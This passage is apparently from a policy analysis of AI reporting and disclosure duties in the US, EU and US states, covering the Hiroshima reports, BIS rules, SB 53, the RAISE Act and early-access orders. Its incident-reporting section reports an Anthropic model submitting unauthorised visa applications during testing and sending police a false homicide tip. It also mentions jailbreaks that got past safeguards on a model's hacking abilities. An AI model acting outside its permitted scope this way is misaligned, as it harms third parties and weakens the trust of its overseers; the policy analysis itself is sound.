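The OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports was fairly favourable (OECD, 2025). It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial tests and AI tools that help to study a model's behaviour. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. But the analysis relied on firms' own accounts, so it cannot show whether a firm manages risk well or only describes it well. Larger firms also have more staff to write their reports, which may make their practices look more advanced.

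The tick boxes have since made it possible to count responses. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. That last figure could help regulators drafting rules for agents, since it suggests where common practice is limited.

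Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports from 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole organisation, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and they often failed to distinguish current practices from planned ones.

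The study also found that some developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, relying on links to documents they had written for other purposes. For example, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the opening questions on risk by referring readers to sections of the company's Transparency Hub. The linked pages may well be thorough, but the company can edit them at any time, so a reader in 2027 may not be able to tell what the answer was in 2025.

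### OpenAI's report beside the compulsory duties

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, filed on 15 April 2025, is more informative. The table compares it with the American survey of January 2024 and with a notice under the EU AI Act. BIS did not publish its survey questions, so the second column uses the subjects in Executive Order 14110.

| Fact | US survey | EU notice | OpenAI's report |
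|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Determined who had to report | Estimate to two significant figures, with the method | No figure |
| Planned training runs | Yes | Yes, once the provider knows that a run will cross 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Computing clusters | Existence, location and computing power | Not required | None |
| Security of model weights | Who holds the weights and how they protect them | Not required | General description |
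| Safety test results | Results of red-team tests | Not required | Description of methods, with links to results for released models |
| Who can read it | US government | European Commission | Anyone |

OpenAI writes that only people whose roles require it have access to unreleased model weights. It has a team that looks for insider threats, and outside auditors review its security at least once a year. The report does not give the number of people with access or the auditors' findings. Omitting these details from a public document is sensible because a thief could use them, but an official cannot judge from the report whether the protection is good enough.

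The answers on testing follow the same pattern. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages. Readers have to consult the model's system card, which describes its capabilities and safety tests, to learn what the testers found. OpenAI links to twelve system cards and addenda, all for products it had already announced. An official could learn a good deal about those products from the twelve documents, but nothing about whatever OpenAI was training that April.

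The voluntary report does contain information about how OpenAI makes decisions that a European notice would not. OpenAI states that a model with a "Critical" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before the company develops it further, and that a board set up with Microsoft reviews some launches.

### The case for voluntary reports

Reporting under the Hiroshima Process has no compute threshold, which is an advantage now that compute is a weaker guide to capability. A duty that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, whereas Anthropic's report describes how the company manages risk regardless of how much compute each model's training used.

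Smaller firms can take part for the same reason. Six of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied had fewer than 250 employees, and three of those had fewer than ten. Bogen and colleagues think writing a report may also help an organisation find gaps in its policies and clarify who is responsible for what. A notification duty doesn't have this effect on small firms because it never applies to them.

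Officials in Tokyo, Ottawa and Paris can also read the same voluntary report without negotiating a treaty or sharing confidential files. Companies can reuse work they have done for the EU. *Bridging frameworks* (2026), an article on the OECD's website by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, cites a comparison in which the French AI safety centre CeSIA found that 80% of the new questions touch on requirements in the AI Act or its code of practice. Of those, 58% have strong or partial alignment, which is about 46% of all the new questions (0.80 × 0.58). The overlap is with the EU's safety and transparency rules rather than its notification duty, because the OECD does not ask for the compute estimate that a notice contains.

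I think the best argument for the Hiroshima reports is that they are published. Anyone, including OpenAI's employees and customers, can compare the company's public answers with its later conduct. Outsiders cannot read the answers to the BIS survey or the notices sent to the European Commission.

### Early notice, selective answers and absentees

The Hiroshima reports give no early warning of a new model. The company in the earlier European example allocates its chips on 4 January 2027, must notify the European Commission by 18 January, and releases its model on 1 June. If it files a Hiroshima report on 15 January 2027, its next is due on 15 January 2028, 362 days after the European deadline and 228 days after the release. The company would not have to mention the model in that second report.

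More frequent reports would not solve this, because the openness that makes the reports useful also limits what companies can disclose in them. The OECD publishes each report in full and forbids participants from including confidential or proprietary information. A company's plan for its next large training run is usually both confidential and proprietary. BIS could ask about such plans because the law protected the answers. The voluntary American arrangement of June 2026 at least encourages companies to give the government access before release.

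The OECD can reduce selective answering but probably cannot eliminate it. The tick boxes make it harder to avoid a question, and Bogen and colleagues suggest adding quantitative measures, examples of good answers and details of any independent audit. But each demand for precision gives companies another reason not to take part. Participants interviewed by researchers at the University of Tokyo objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices, but that companies with strong practices may lose interest if readers cannot distinguish their reports from others'.

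Companies face very few consequences for not reporting. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had reported by the time of the study. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large customers count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. That might persuade developers that sell to governments to report, but it would have less effect on those that earn their money from consumers or keep their best models for their own use.

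### What a government could learn from the reports alone

Ségerie and Salter present the Hiroshima reports as a complement to EU law, not a replacement. Nor could the reports replace compute-triggered notification. A government that had no notification law and relied entirely on the OECD's website could not find out which companies had trained a model above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, who was about to start such a run, or where the chips were. It also could not compile an accurate list of frontier developers, because the list would leave out Meta and xAI and include the school and the transport operator.

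The reports could show what participating companies publicly claim to do about risk. After an incident, officials could compare what happened with what the company had written about isolating its tests, and ask it to explain any difference. They could do this only if they already knew about the incident and the company was one that reports. Officials could also see which precautions were common enough to require of every company without much disruption.

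Adding a question on compute would help only in part. Companies could state which of their released models exceeded 10^25 FLOP, which would reveal little that competitors could not estimate. Unreleased models and future runs would need a confidential annex. The OECD could in principle collect one, since its rules let it request supporting information that it does not publish. The annex would resemble the quarterly notice that BIS proposed in 2024, except that a company unwilling to complete it could leave the programme.

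## How reporting duties grew from compute facts to safety test results

Critics accused the US government of mission creep, or obtaining a power for one purpose and gradually using it for others. They said officials justified the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 as a way to count very large models and computing clusters, then used it to collect evidence about whether the models were safe. That criticism does not apply to the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire, which was about safety from the start.

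### Testing the charge against the American texts

The red-team item was already in the order when Biden signed it, and the order gave safety as one aim of the whole duty. It also named four hazards. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, had written guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests of whether a model

- made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use
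- discovered software flaws and ways to exploit them
- influenced real or virtual events
- could copy or spread itself.

BIS's proposed rule widened the scope in September 2024. It added a fourth topic for follow-up questions to the three in the order: "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models, or to risks that concern national security. BIS's introduction, printed in the Federal Register, attributes all four to the order, but someone at BIS probably copied the order's list and added the fourth item. The word "and" comes before the third item, the third item ends with a full stop, and a later sentence refers back to "obligations 1–3".

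BIS also left the list open. Its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the four topics, which could mean either that BIS was free to ask about other things or that it had to. Either way, a company could not tell from the regulation what BIS would ask.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training activities and their security | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership and security of model weights | Yes | Yes |
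| Red-team results and related safety measures | Yes, based on NIST guidance once it existed | Yes, with no mention of NIST guidance |
| Other information on safety, reliability or national security risks | No | Yes |
| Questions on further subjects | No | Allowed |

The charge is therefore wrong about red-team results but right about the last two rows. BIS may have gone beyond the order's list earlier, since SIIA's comment implies that the January 2024 survey asked about pauses in development. But the order told companies to describe their "measures" to meet safety objectives, and a pause is arguably one of these.

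### Whether the Defense Production Act covered safety tests

A second dispute was whether Congress had given the President power to demand this information. Section 705 of the DPA lets him obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

BIS argued that safety data belongs in such a study. Makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites, radar and security software already use AI models. Because other countries are building AI into their defences, BIS expected American contractors to need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. A contractor cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably where an accident could kill someone, or one that an enemy can disable. Officials who want to know what the defence industry can supply therefore need to know how many models there are and how developers tested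 and protected them.

Critics replied that Congress wrote the DPA to deal with production and shortages. The Act's best-known powers let the President put defence orders ahead of civilian ones and pay for extra production capacity. Section 705 lets officials request information for "the enforcement or the administration of" the Act, which critics read as limiting them to information that helps them use those powers. They argued that asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon does nothing to relieve a shortage, and looks more like research for a safety law that Congress had not passed.

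The leading developers do not seem to have joined this attack in their comments on the rule. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to authorise the duty explicitly, which would have protected it from a legal challenge as well as from a new President.

BIS had the better case on the quarterly cycle. Section 705 lets the President "require such reports" by regulation, and that text fits a repeated duty even though the government has mostly used it for one-off studies. BIS was also persuasive about reliability and security, because a study of whether steelmakers could supply the navy's shipyards would cover the quality of the steel as well as the tonnage.

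The biological questions were harder to justify, because a model's ability to help an amateur make a pathogen has almost no bearing on whether a tank manufacturer can depend on it. BIS answered that the government had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who use such models, and might need to invest in countermeasures. The DPA's definition of national defence includes homeland security, which supports this argument. But the argument depends on an investment that nobody had yet proposed, and the same reasoning would let officials put questions about almost any dangerous product into an industrial survey.

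The fourth topic was the most vulnerable to legal challenge because it covered risks to "national security". The DPA's definition of national defence does not use that phrase, which can cover much more. A judge could have upheld the first three topics and struck out this one. BIS also could not count on courts to defer to its reading of the Act, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court had ended deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. On the other hand, section 705 lets the President decide what information is "necessary or appropriate". No court appears to have settled the question, since BIS never adopted the rule.

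### Why officials ask for more

Officials can seldom decide what to do from facts about compute alone. Suppose BIS learns on 15 April that a company will start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in June. The official handling the notice cannot tell whether to warn the Pentagon, propose an export control or simply file it. She asks what the model is for, and the company says it will write software. She asks whether the model can find security flaws, and the company says it tested an earlier version, so she asks for the results. Each question is reasonable, and together they lead BIS to collect safety information as well as facts about compute.

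The proposed procedure made it easy to add questions, because every notice of a large run would have started a round of them. Once an official has a contact at the company, asking another question takes her a few minutes, but the company has to do the work of answering it. If 15 companies each spent ten hours a quarter on one extra question, that would take 15 × 10 × 4 = 600 hours a year, or 12% of the 5,000 hours that BIS estimated for the whole duty. Eight such questions would take 4,800 hours and nearly double the total.

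Federal agencies normally need approval from the White House budget office before they send the same questions to many companies. BIS planned to use an approval it already had for industry surveys, most of which ask about subjects such as employment, supply chains, finances and production. It also judged that the extra 5,000 hours did not require a new estimate of the burden under that approval. Using the existing approval would have saved time, but it also meant that BIS would not have had to justify the AI reports as a separate collection.

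Regulators can also start asking about more than compute without any expansion of the law. The European AI Office's requests of August 2026 were about security and outside evaluation rather than compute, but the AI Act had already given the office safety duties to enforce.

### Costs to candour, secrecy and trust

The most serious drawback of a duty to report safety test results is that it can discourage candid testing. Executive Order 14110 did not make testing compulsory, so a company that ran no tests would have had no results to report, and would have looked safer on paper than one that ran 20 tests and reported three alarming results. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to run fewer tests or write less down. There is no public evidence that any developer did this after the 2024 survey, but outsiders would probably not have noticed. A duty to report only compute creates no such incentive,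 because a company cannot train a model without using compute.

Test results are also more dangerous to store than compute facts. A report on which requests got a model to help with a pathogen is useful to anyone who can access that model, as long as the weakness remains, whereas a thief gains little from learning that a run used 2 × 10^26 operations. BIS wanted both kinds of information for the same programme.

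Trust suffers when companies expect their answers to lead to stricter rules, and some supporters of reporting openly say the answers should. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations argued that transparency is not enough without binding standards from Congress. They also asked for mandatory independent audits. Their position is reasonable, but it gives companies reason to treat each new disclosure as a step towards regulation.

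Despite these drawbacks, a reporting duty may sometimes need to grow, since the AI Office's experience suggests that a duty confined to compute leaves officials without the facts they need. Who widens the duty matters more than whether it grows. If Congress adds a question about biological weapons, companies can argue against it beforehand and everyone can read the result, but if an official adds it under "other information", only the companies that receive the question may know.

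### Wider disclosure proposals in 2026

Several American proposals from 2026 would explicitly require safety information, and some still use compute to determine which developers must provide it. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decide what developers must tell the agency and the public, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* lists three triggers: more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or a training run above 10^26 operations.

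Beyond compute, the required disclosures include training data, known risks, incident monitoring and a summary of how the model performed in evaluations. The law firm Alston & Bird describes these as the minimum, so the FTC could add to them. The list in the BIS proposal is also open-ended, but here Congress would have made that choice.

Section 111 of a House discussion draft from June would make frontier developers disclose information about their models, and section 112 would require a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators prepared another disclosure measure in September, which the FTC would enforce.

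ARI's proposal departs furthest from the original idea of counting models. In October the group proposed that major developers disclose whether and how much they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, notes that the proposal came while a White House task force was working out the government's relationship with developers.

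The reason to ask about this kind of automation is that it could make other information go out of date faster. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published on 30 November explains that more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. If progress speeds up, developers and governments may have too little time to measure a model's abilities and test safeguards before the next model arrives. The institute thinks progress could also slow down. A compute figure would not help officials tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

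*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already described a duty of this kind in detail in August. The duty would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second test is based on spending instead of revenue, the duty could cover a well-funded start-up that New York's register would miss. One large run is also enough to bring a company's research under the duty, even if its later models stay below 10^26.

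Each covered developer would file a confidential quarterly report, modelled on the reports that listed companies send to the US securities regulator. The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous research and the share of AI outputs that a person examines. If AI agents produced 200,000 pieces of research work in a quarter and staff examined 10,000, the company would report a review rate of 5%. It would also have to say whether the reviewers could realistically judge the work, since a supervisor who receives 40 outputs an hour has 90 seconds for each.

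Between quarterly reports, a company would have four business days to report a material change. If it discovered one on Friday 5 March 2027, its report would be due on Thursday 11 March. Under BIS's proposed calendar, the next notice would have been due on 15 April.

ARI's proposal states its purpose and would need an act of Congress, so it is not mission creep. It does show how far the subject of reporting has moved since 2023, when the government wanted to know how much compute a company used to train a model. ARI wants the government to know how much of a company's compute is running research without people.

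### The incident-reporting demand of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Trump administration told AI companies that they must report incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement by the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. The leaders called the process "not optional" and told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

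The demand followed a report from Anthropic that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications during testing, one in May and 19 in August, through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and the model did not break into the department's systems. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

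Companies' legal duty to report is doubtful. The task force's statement cites a memorandum of understanding with AI companies but no statute, and Curi and colleagues found no explanation of penalties or enforcement. Trump had called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and, according to the White House, discussed no new laws or rules. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach.

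This demand shows the same pressure to widen reporting, because one company's disclosure led to a demand on the whole industry the same day. It has no threshold, though, and did not grow out of the revoked reporting duty or any other compute duty. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is to build a reporting system that Stan describes as covering breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) "and other issues". "Other issues" is as open-ended as BIS's fourth topic, and jailbreaks alone could produce many reports. If a company had 10 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 involved a successful jailbreak, it would have 100 to report every day.

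The visa case also shows why officials will probably ask for more. The first application was in May, but Anthropic did not discover the incidents until late September, so a rule requiring immediate disclosure could have sped up the report by at most a few weeks. To learn of such incidents sooner, the government would have to ask about safety practices, specifically how companies monitor their models during tests.

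The statement may also have discouraged candour. Anthropic itself contacted the government, and the task force responded with a public warning about "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". Other companies could conclude that they should report faster, but also that it is safer not to search old test records too thoroughly.

### Ways to keep the scope steady

A closed list of topics is the simplest safeguard, provided it binds the agency asking the questions. The order's list was closed, but less than a year later BIS tried to add to it by regulation. If Congress had put the three topics in a statute, BIS could not have added a fourth without going back to Congress.

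A list written in 2023 would probably not have mentioned automated research. In its blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress set four broad categories of disclosure and let the regulator choose the subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines. That is a sensible compromise, although one category, "safety, evaluation, and oversight", could cover nearly any question about safety. The blueprint is less balanced on the risks that companies must address in their published safety frameworks, because the regulator could add new areas of risk but only Congress could remove those in the statute.

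Publishing the list matters as much as closing it. The administration has not released its framework for government access to new models, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that even which models it covers is unclear. If officials widened an unpublished framework, outsiders would have no earlier text to compare it with.

ARI's whole regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review each part first. But nine years allows 36 quarterly filings, and new questions could become routine well before the review. It would be better to let each question expire separately, for example after four quarters, unless the agency could identify a decision that the answers had informed. Under such a rule, BIS would have had to identify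 a decision informed by its 2024 survey, at least confidentially, or stop asking those questions.

Collecting each type of data under its own legal power would keep disputes about safety tests from disrupting the count of models. BIS relied on section 705 for all its reporting questions. If a judge had ruled that questions about biological tests fell outside that section, companies might have challenged the other questions too. Congress could authorise compute notices, test results and incident reports in three separate sections, each with its own purpose and rules on who may see the answers. The EU already does this in part, since a provider's notice and the AI Office's formal requests rest on different articles of the AI Act. However, separation could prevent officials from comparing records, such as a company's cluster reports and its training reports.

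Rules on how officials may use the answers can make developers less reluctant to be candid. Under ARI's blueprint, a developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for correcting an honest mistake or for a truthful disclosure "alone". The word "alone" leaves the regulator free to use a filing to judge whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. If the framework promised that staff would examine 5% of the agents' work and the developer truthfully reported 1%, the regulator could penalise it for breaking the promise.

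## Whether reporting-only triggers lasted longer than safety duties

A duty that only requires a company to inform the government ought to be easier to defend than one that changes what the company builds or sells. Complying costs less, so companies have less reason to fight it and politicians gain less by repealing it. If so, reporting duties should outlast safety duties.

The hypothesis is that light duties become law more easily and stay in force longer. The American and European record from 2023 to 2026 supports the first claim much better than the second.

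| Measure | What it required | Legal form | Opponents or objections | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Reports on training, weights, tests and clusters | Executive order | Republican Party; critics of using the DPA | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Export licences for the weights of some models above 10^26 operations | Federal regulation | Nvidia and Oracle, among others | Trump administration declined to enforce it |
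| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, shutdown capability, audits, incident reports | Bill | OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and others | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks that developers must follow, incident reports | Statute | Some technology trade groups | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 text | Safety plans, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, incident reports | Statute | AI investors | Legislature rewrote it before it took effect |
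| RAISE Act, 2026 text | Published frameworks, incident reports, a register | Statute | Supporters of federal pre-emption | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Notification above 10^25 FLOP | EU regulation | Companies that wanted a two-year pause | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Testing, risk reduction, security | EU regulation | The same companies | In force since August 2025 |
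| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | EU regulation | The same companies | EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory; early access to models | Executive order | Technology leaders who feared licensing; critics of its secrecy | In use, but unpublished |

### Why Trump revoked the American duty

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 comes closest to a clean test because it required companies only to report. It lasted 448 days, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. The safety duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act had already applied for 490 days by 5 December 2026.

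Trump had promised the revocation before the election. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party pledged to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The party also accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. On his first day in office, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once, without giving a separate reason for the one on AI. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he described the earlier policies as barriers to American innovation and told officials to review what agencies had done under them. A White House fact sheet added that Biden's order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies.

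Opponents may have objected to reporting itself, to the use of the Defense Production Act (DPA), or to the order as a whole. The party's and the President's statements best fit an objection to the whole order. Most of the order had nothing to do with compute. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs among its subjects, and the complaint about left-wing ideas makes more sense as an attack on those parts than on the reporting requirement.

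The fact sheet is the best evidence of an objection to reporting. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, counts only two main kinds of regulation of AI and cloud companies in the order and considers both small, so the fact sheet's phrase "burdensome requirements" can hardly refer to much else. Other critics made the legal argument about the DPA, and Trump did not use it in either of his orders. If it had been the main problem, he could have asked Congress for a statute and kept the reporting requirements.

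The companies that had to report did little to end the duty. Their trade associations wanted fewer reports, but none of the leading developers had objected to mandatory reporting itself. This did not protect the duty, because the decision belonged to a president who had campaigned against the executive order that contained it.

The Trump administration also dropped a much heavier duty. Days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still describes the rule as subject to a non-enforcement policy. The administration dropped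 the reporting duty and the licensing duty within four months of each other, and the burden on companies made little difference to the outcome.

### California rejects one law and passes another

California Governor Gavin Newsom's two decisions give the hypothesis better support. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, and at that rate a developer would have reached the cost threshold only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

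Developers above both thresholds would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have needed a way to switch off models they controlled. OpenAI warned that such burdens could drive businesses out of the state, and Representative Nancy Pelosi urged a veto, according to Fortune (2024). The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called it "light-touch" and close to what the companies had already promised voluntarily.

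In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's trigger. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He agreed that companies must adopt safety protocols and did not criticise the bill's reporting duties.

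Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, although it uses the same 10^26 threshold. This suggests that he did not object to a compute threshold in itself. He said that SB 53 balanced public protection with the industry's growth. It imposes a lighter burden than the vetoed bill, with no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a risky model, and legislators removed an audit requirement before the final vote. This fits Heim and Koessler's rule of proportion, under which a crude trigger is tolerable when little depends on it.

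Companies' comments changed too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI did not repeat its warning about businesses leaving California and instead asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had joined a similar federal or European arrangement.

Besides the lighter content, the circumstances had also changed between the two years. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Newsom asked outside experts for advice after the veto, and their report set out an approach of trusting companies to design their own safeguards while officials verify them. By September 2025, the Senate had also refused to stop states from regulating AI, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law, which made a state law easier to justify.

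SB 53 shows that a modest safety duty can pass along with reporting requirements. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can fine them if they don't. SB 1047 would have required incident reports and identity checks on the customers of large computing clusters. Those provisions might have passed by themselves, but the governor vetoed the whole bill, including its shutdown requirement.

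### New York exchanges a ban for a register

The same people wrote both versions of New York's law, the RAISE Act, so fewer other things differed between them. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 included a safety duty that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

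The Act's opponents were well funded. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, one of the Act's sponsors, as its first target. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

A single negotiation reduced the safety duty and expanded the reporting duties. It removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original figures. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although California allows 15 days, and added a register of large developers.

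Hochul said the changes were meant to give the two states a common benchmark. Copying California would explain the missing ban, since California has none, but not the shorter deadline or the register. The deadline and the register are where New York went further than California, and both concern information. This is the strongest evidence that officials under pressure give up safety duties before reporting duties.

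Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 is a counterexample, because it includes the annual outside audit that California's legislators had dropped. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking abilities in April. Illinois legislators finished their bill after that shift and accepted an audit that had been too much for California ten months earlier, so the political mood may matter as much as how demanding a duty is.

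### What the EU postponed and what it kept

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, including its rules for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, and the delay became law in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus.

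For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026.

The EU case does not clearly fit the hypothesis. The EU delayed a heavy set of safety duties and kept a one-page notice, but in the same review it also kept the safety duties of Article 55, which have applied since the same day as the notification duty.

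The Commission explained that companies were supposed to meet the high-risk rules by following technical standards, and that the bodies writing those standards were late. This explanation had little to do with the difference between reporting and safety. Providers of general-purpose models already knew how to comply because they had a code of practice from July 2025. There are also at most a few dozen developers near 10^25 FLOP, while thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers use AI in ways that the high-risk rules cover.

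One part of the Omnibus counts against the hypothesis. The original Act requires providers to register a system in an EU database if it falls in a high-risk field, even if they conclude that it poses no significant risk. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement as unnecessary paperwork, but the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to reinstate it. A registration duty that is easy to meet may also seem to achieve little, which makes it an obvious concession to companies that ask for simpler rules.

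### Early access in place of compute reports

For more than sixteen months after the revocation, no federal order asked AI developers as a group to report or share their largest models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), changed that on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before a public launch.

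Even this voluntary scheme met resistance, partly because some critics expected it to become stricter. Trump had planned to sign an order in May, but calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly led him to cancel the ceremony hours before it began. Some objected that reviews would slow American companies in the race with China. According to Lawfare, others feared that a voluntary review "could harden into a de facto licensing regime". Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

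#### Who is covered

The order's definition does not use compute. Officials are to develop a classified process for measuring models' abilities in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be covered. A developer therefore has to ask whether its model is covered, whereas under the 2023 order it could work this out itself by multiplying parameters by tokens.

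The framework that followed does not seem to use compute either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two. A source told Axios in September that the practical test is that the government tells companies they know when they are making a new frontier model. The White House has not published the framework, so it could contain a compute figure, but nobody who has seen it has reported one.

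This approach can include a dangerous model that used little compute, which a 10^26 threshold would miss. It excludes all open models, however dangerous. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible, so the framework gives less warning than BIS's quarterly notices would have. The 2023 order did not call for companies to hand over models for testing, and the 2026 order does not call for information about training runs or clusters, although PPC Land describes the new arrangement as closely mirroring the duty that Trump revoked.

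#### The export controls of June 2026

Section 3(c) of the new order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

The department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, even an employee in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic replied that it could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown traces the letter to a warning from another American company that researchers had got past the safeguards and reached the models' hacking abilities.

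On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department relaxed the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5. The letter named products, so compute had no role in deciding who was affected.

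The legal basis for the letter was new. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and had for years advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

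OpenAI said in early June that it would take part in the voluntary reviews (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days later and one day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the public release.

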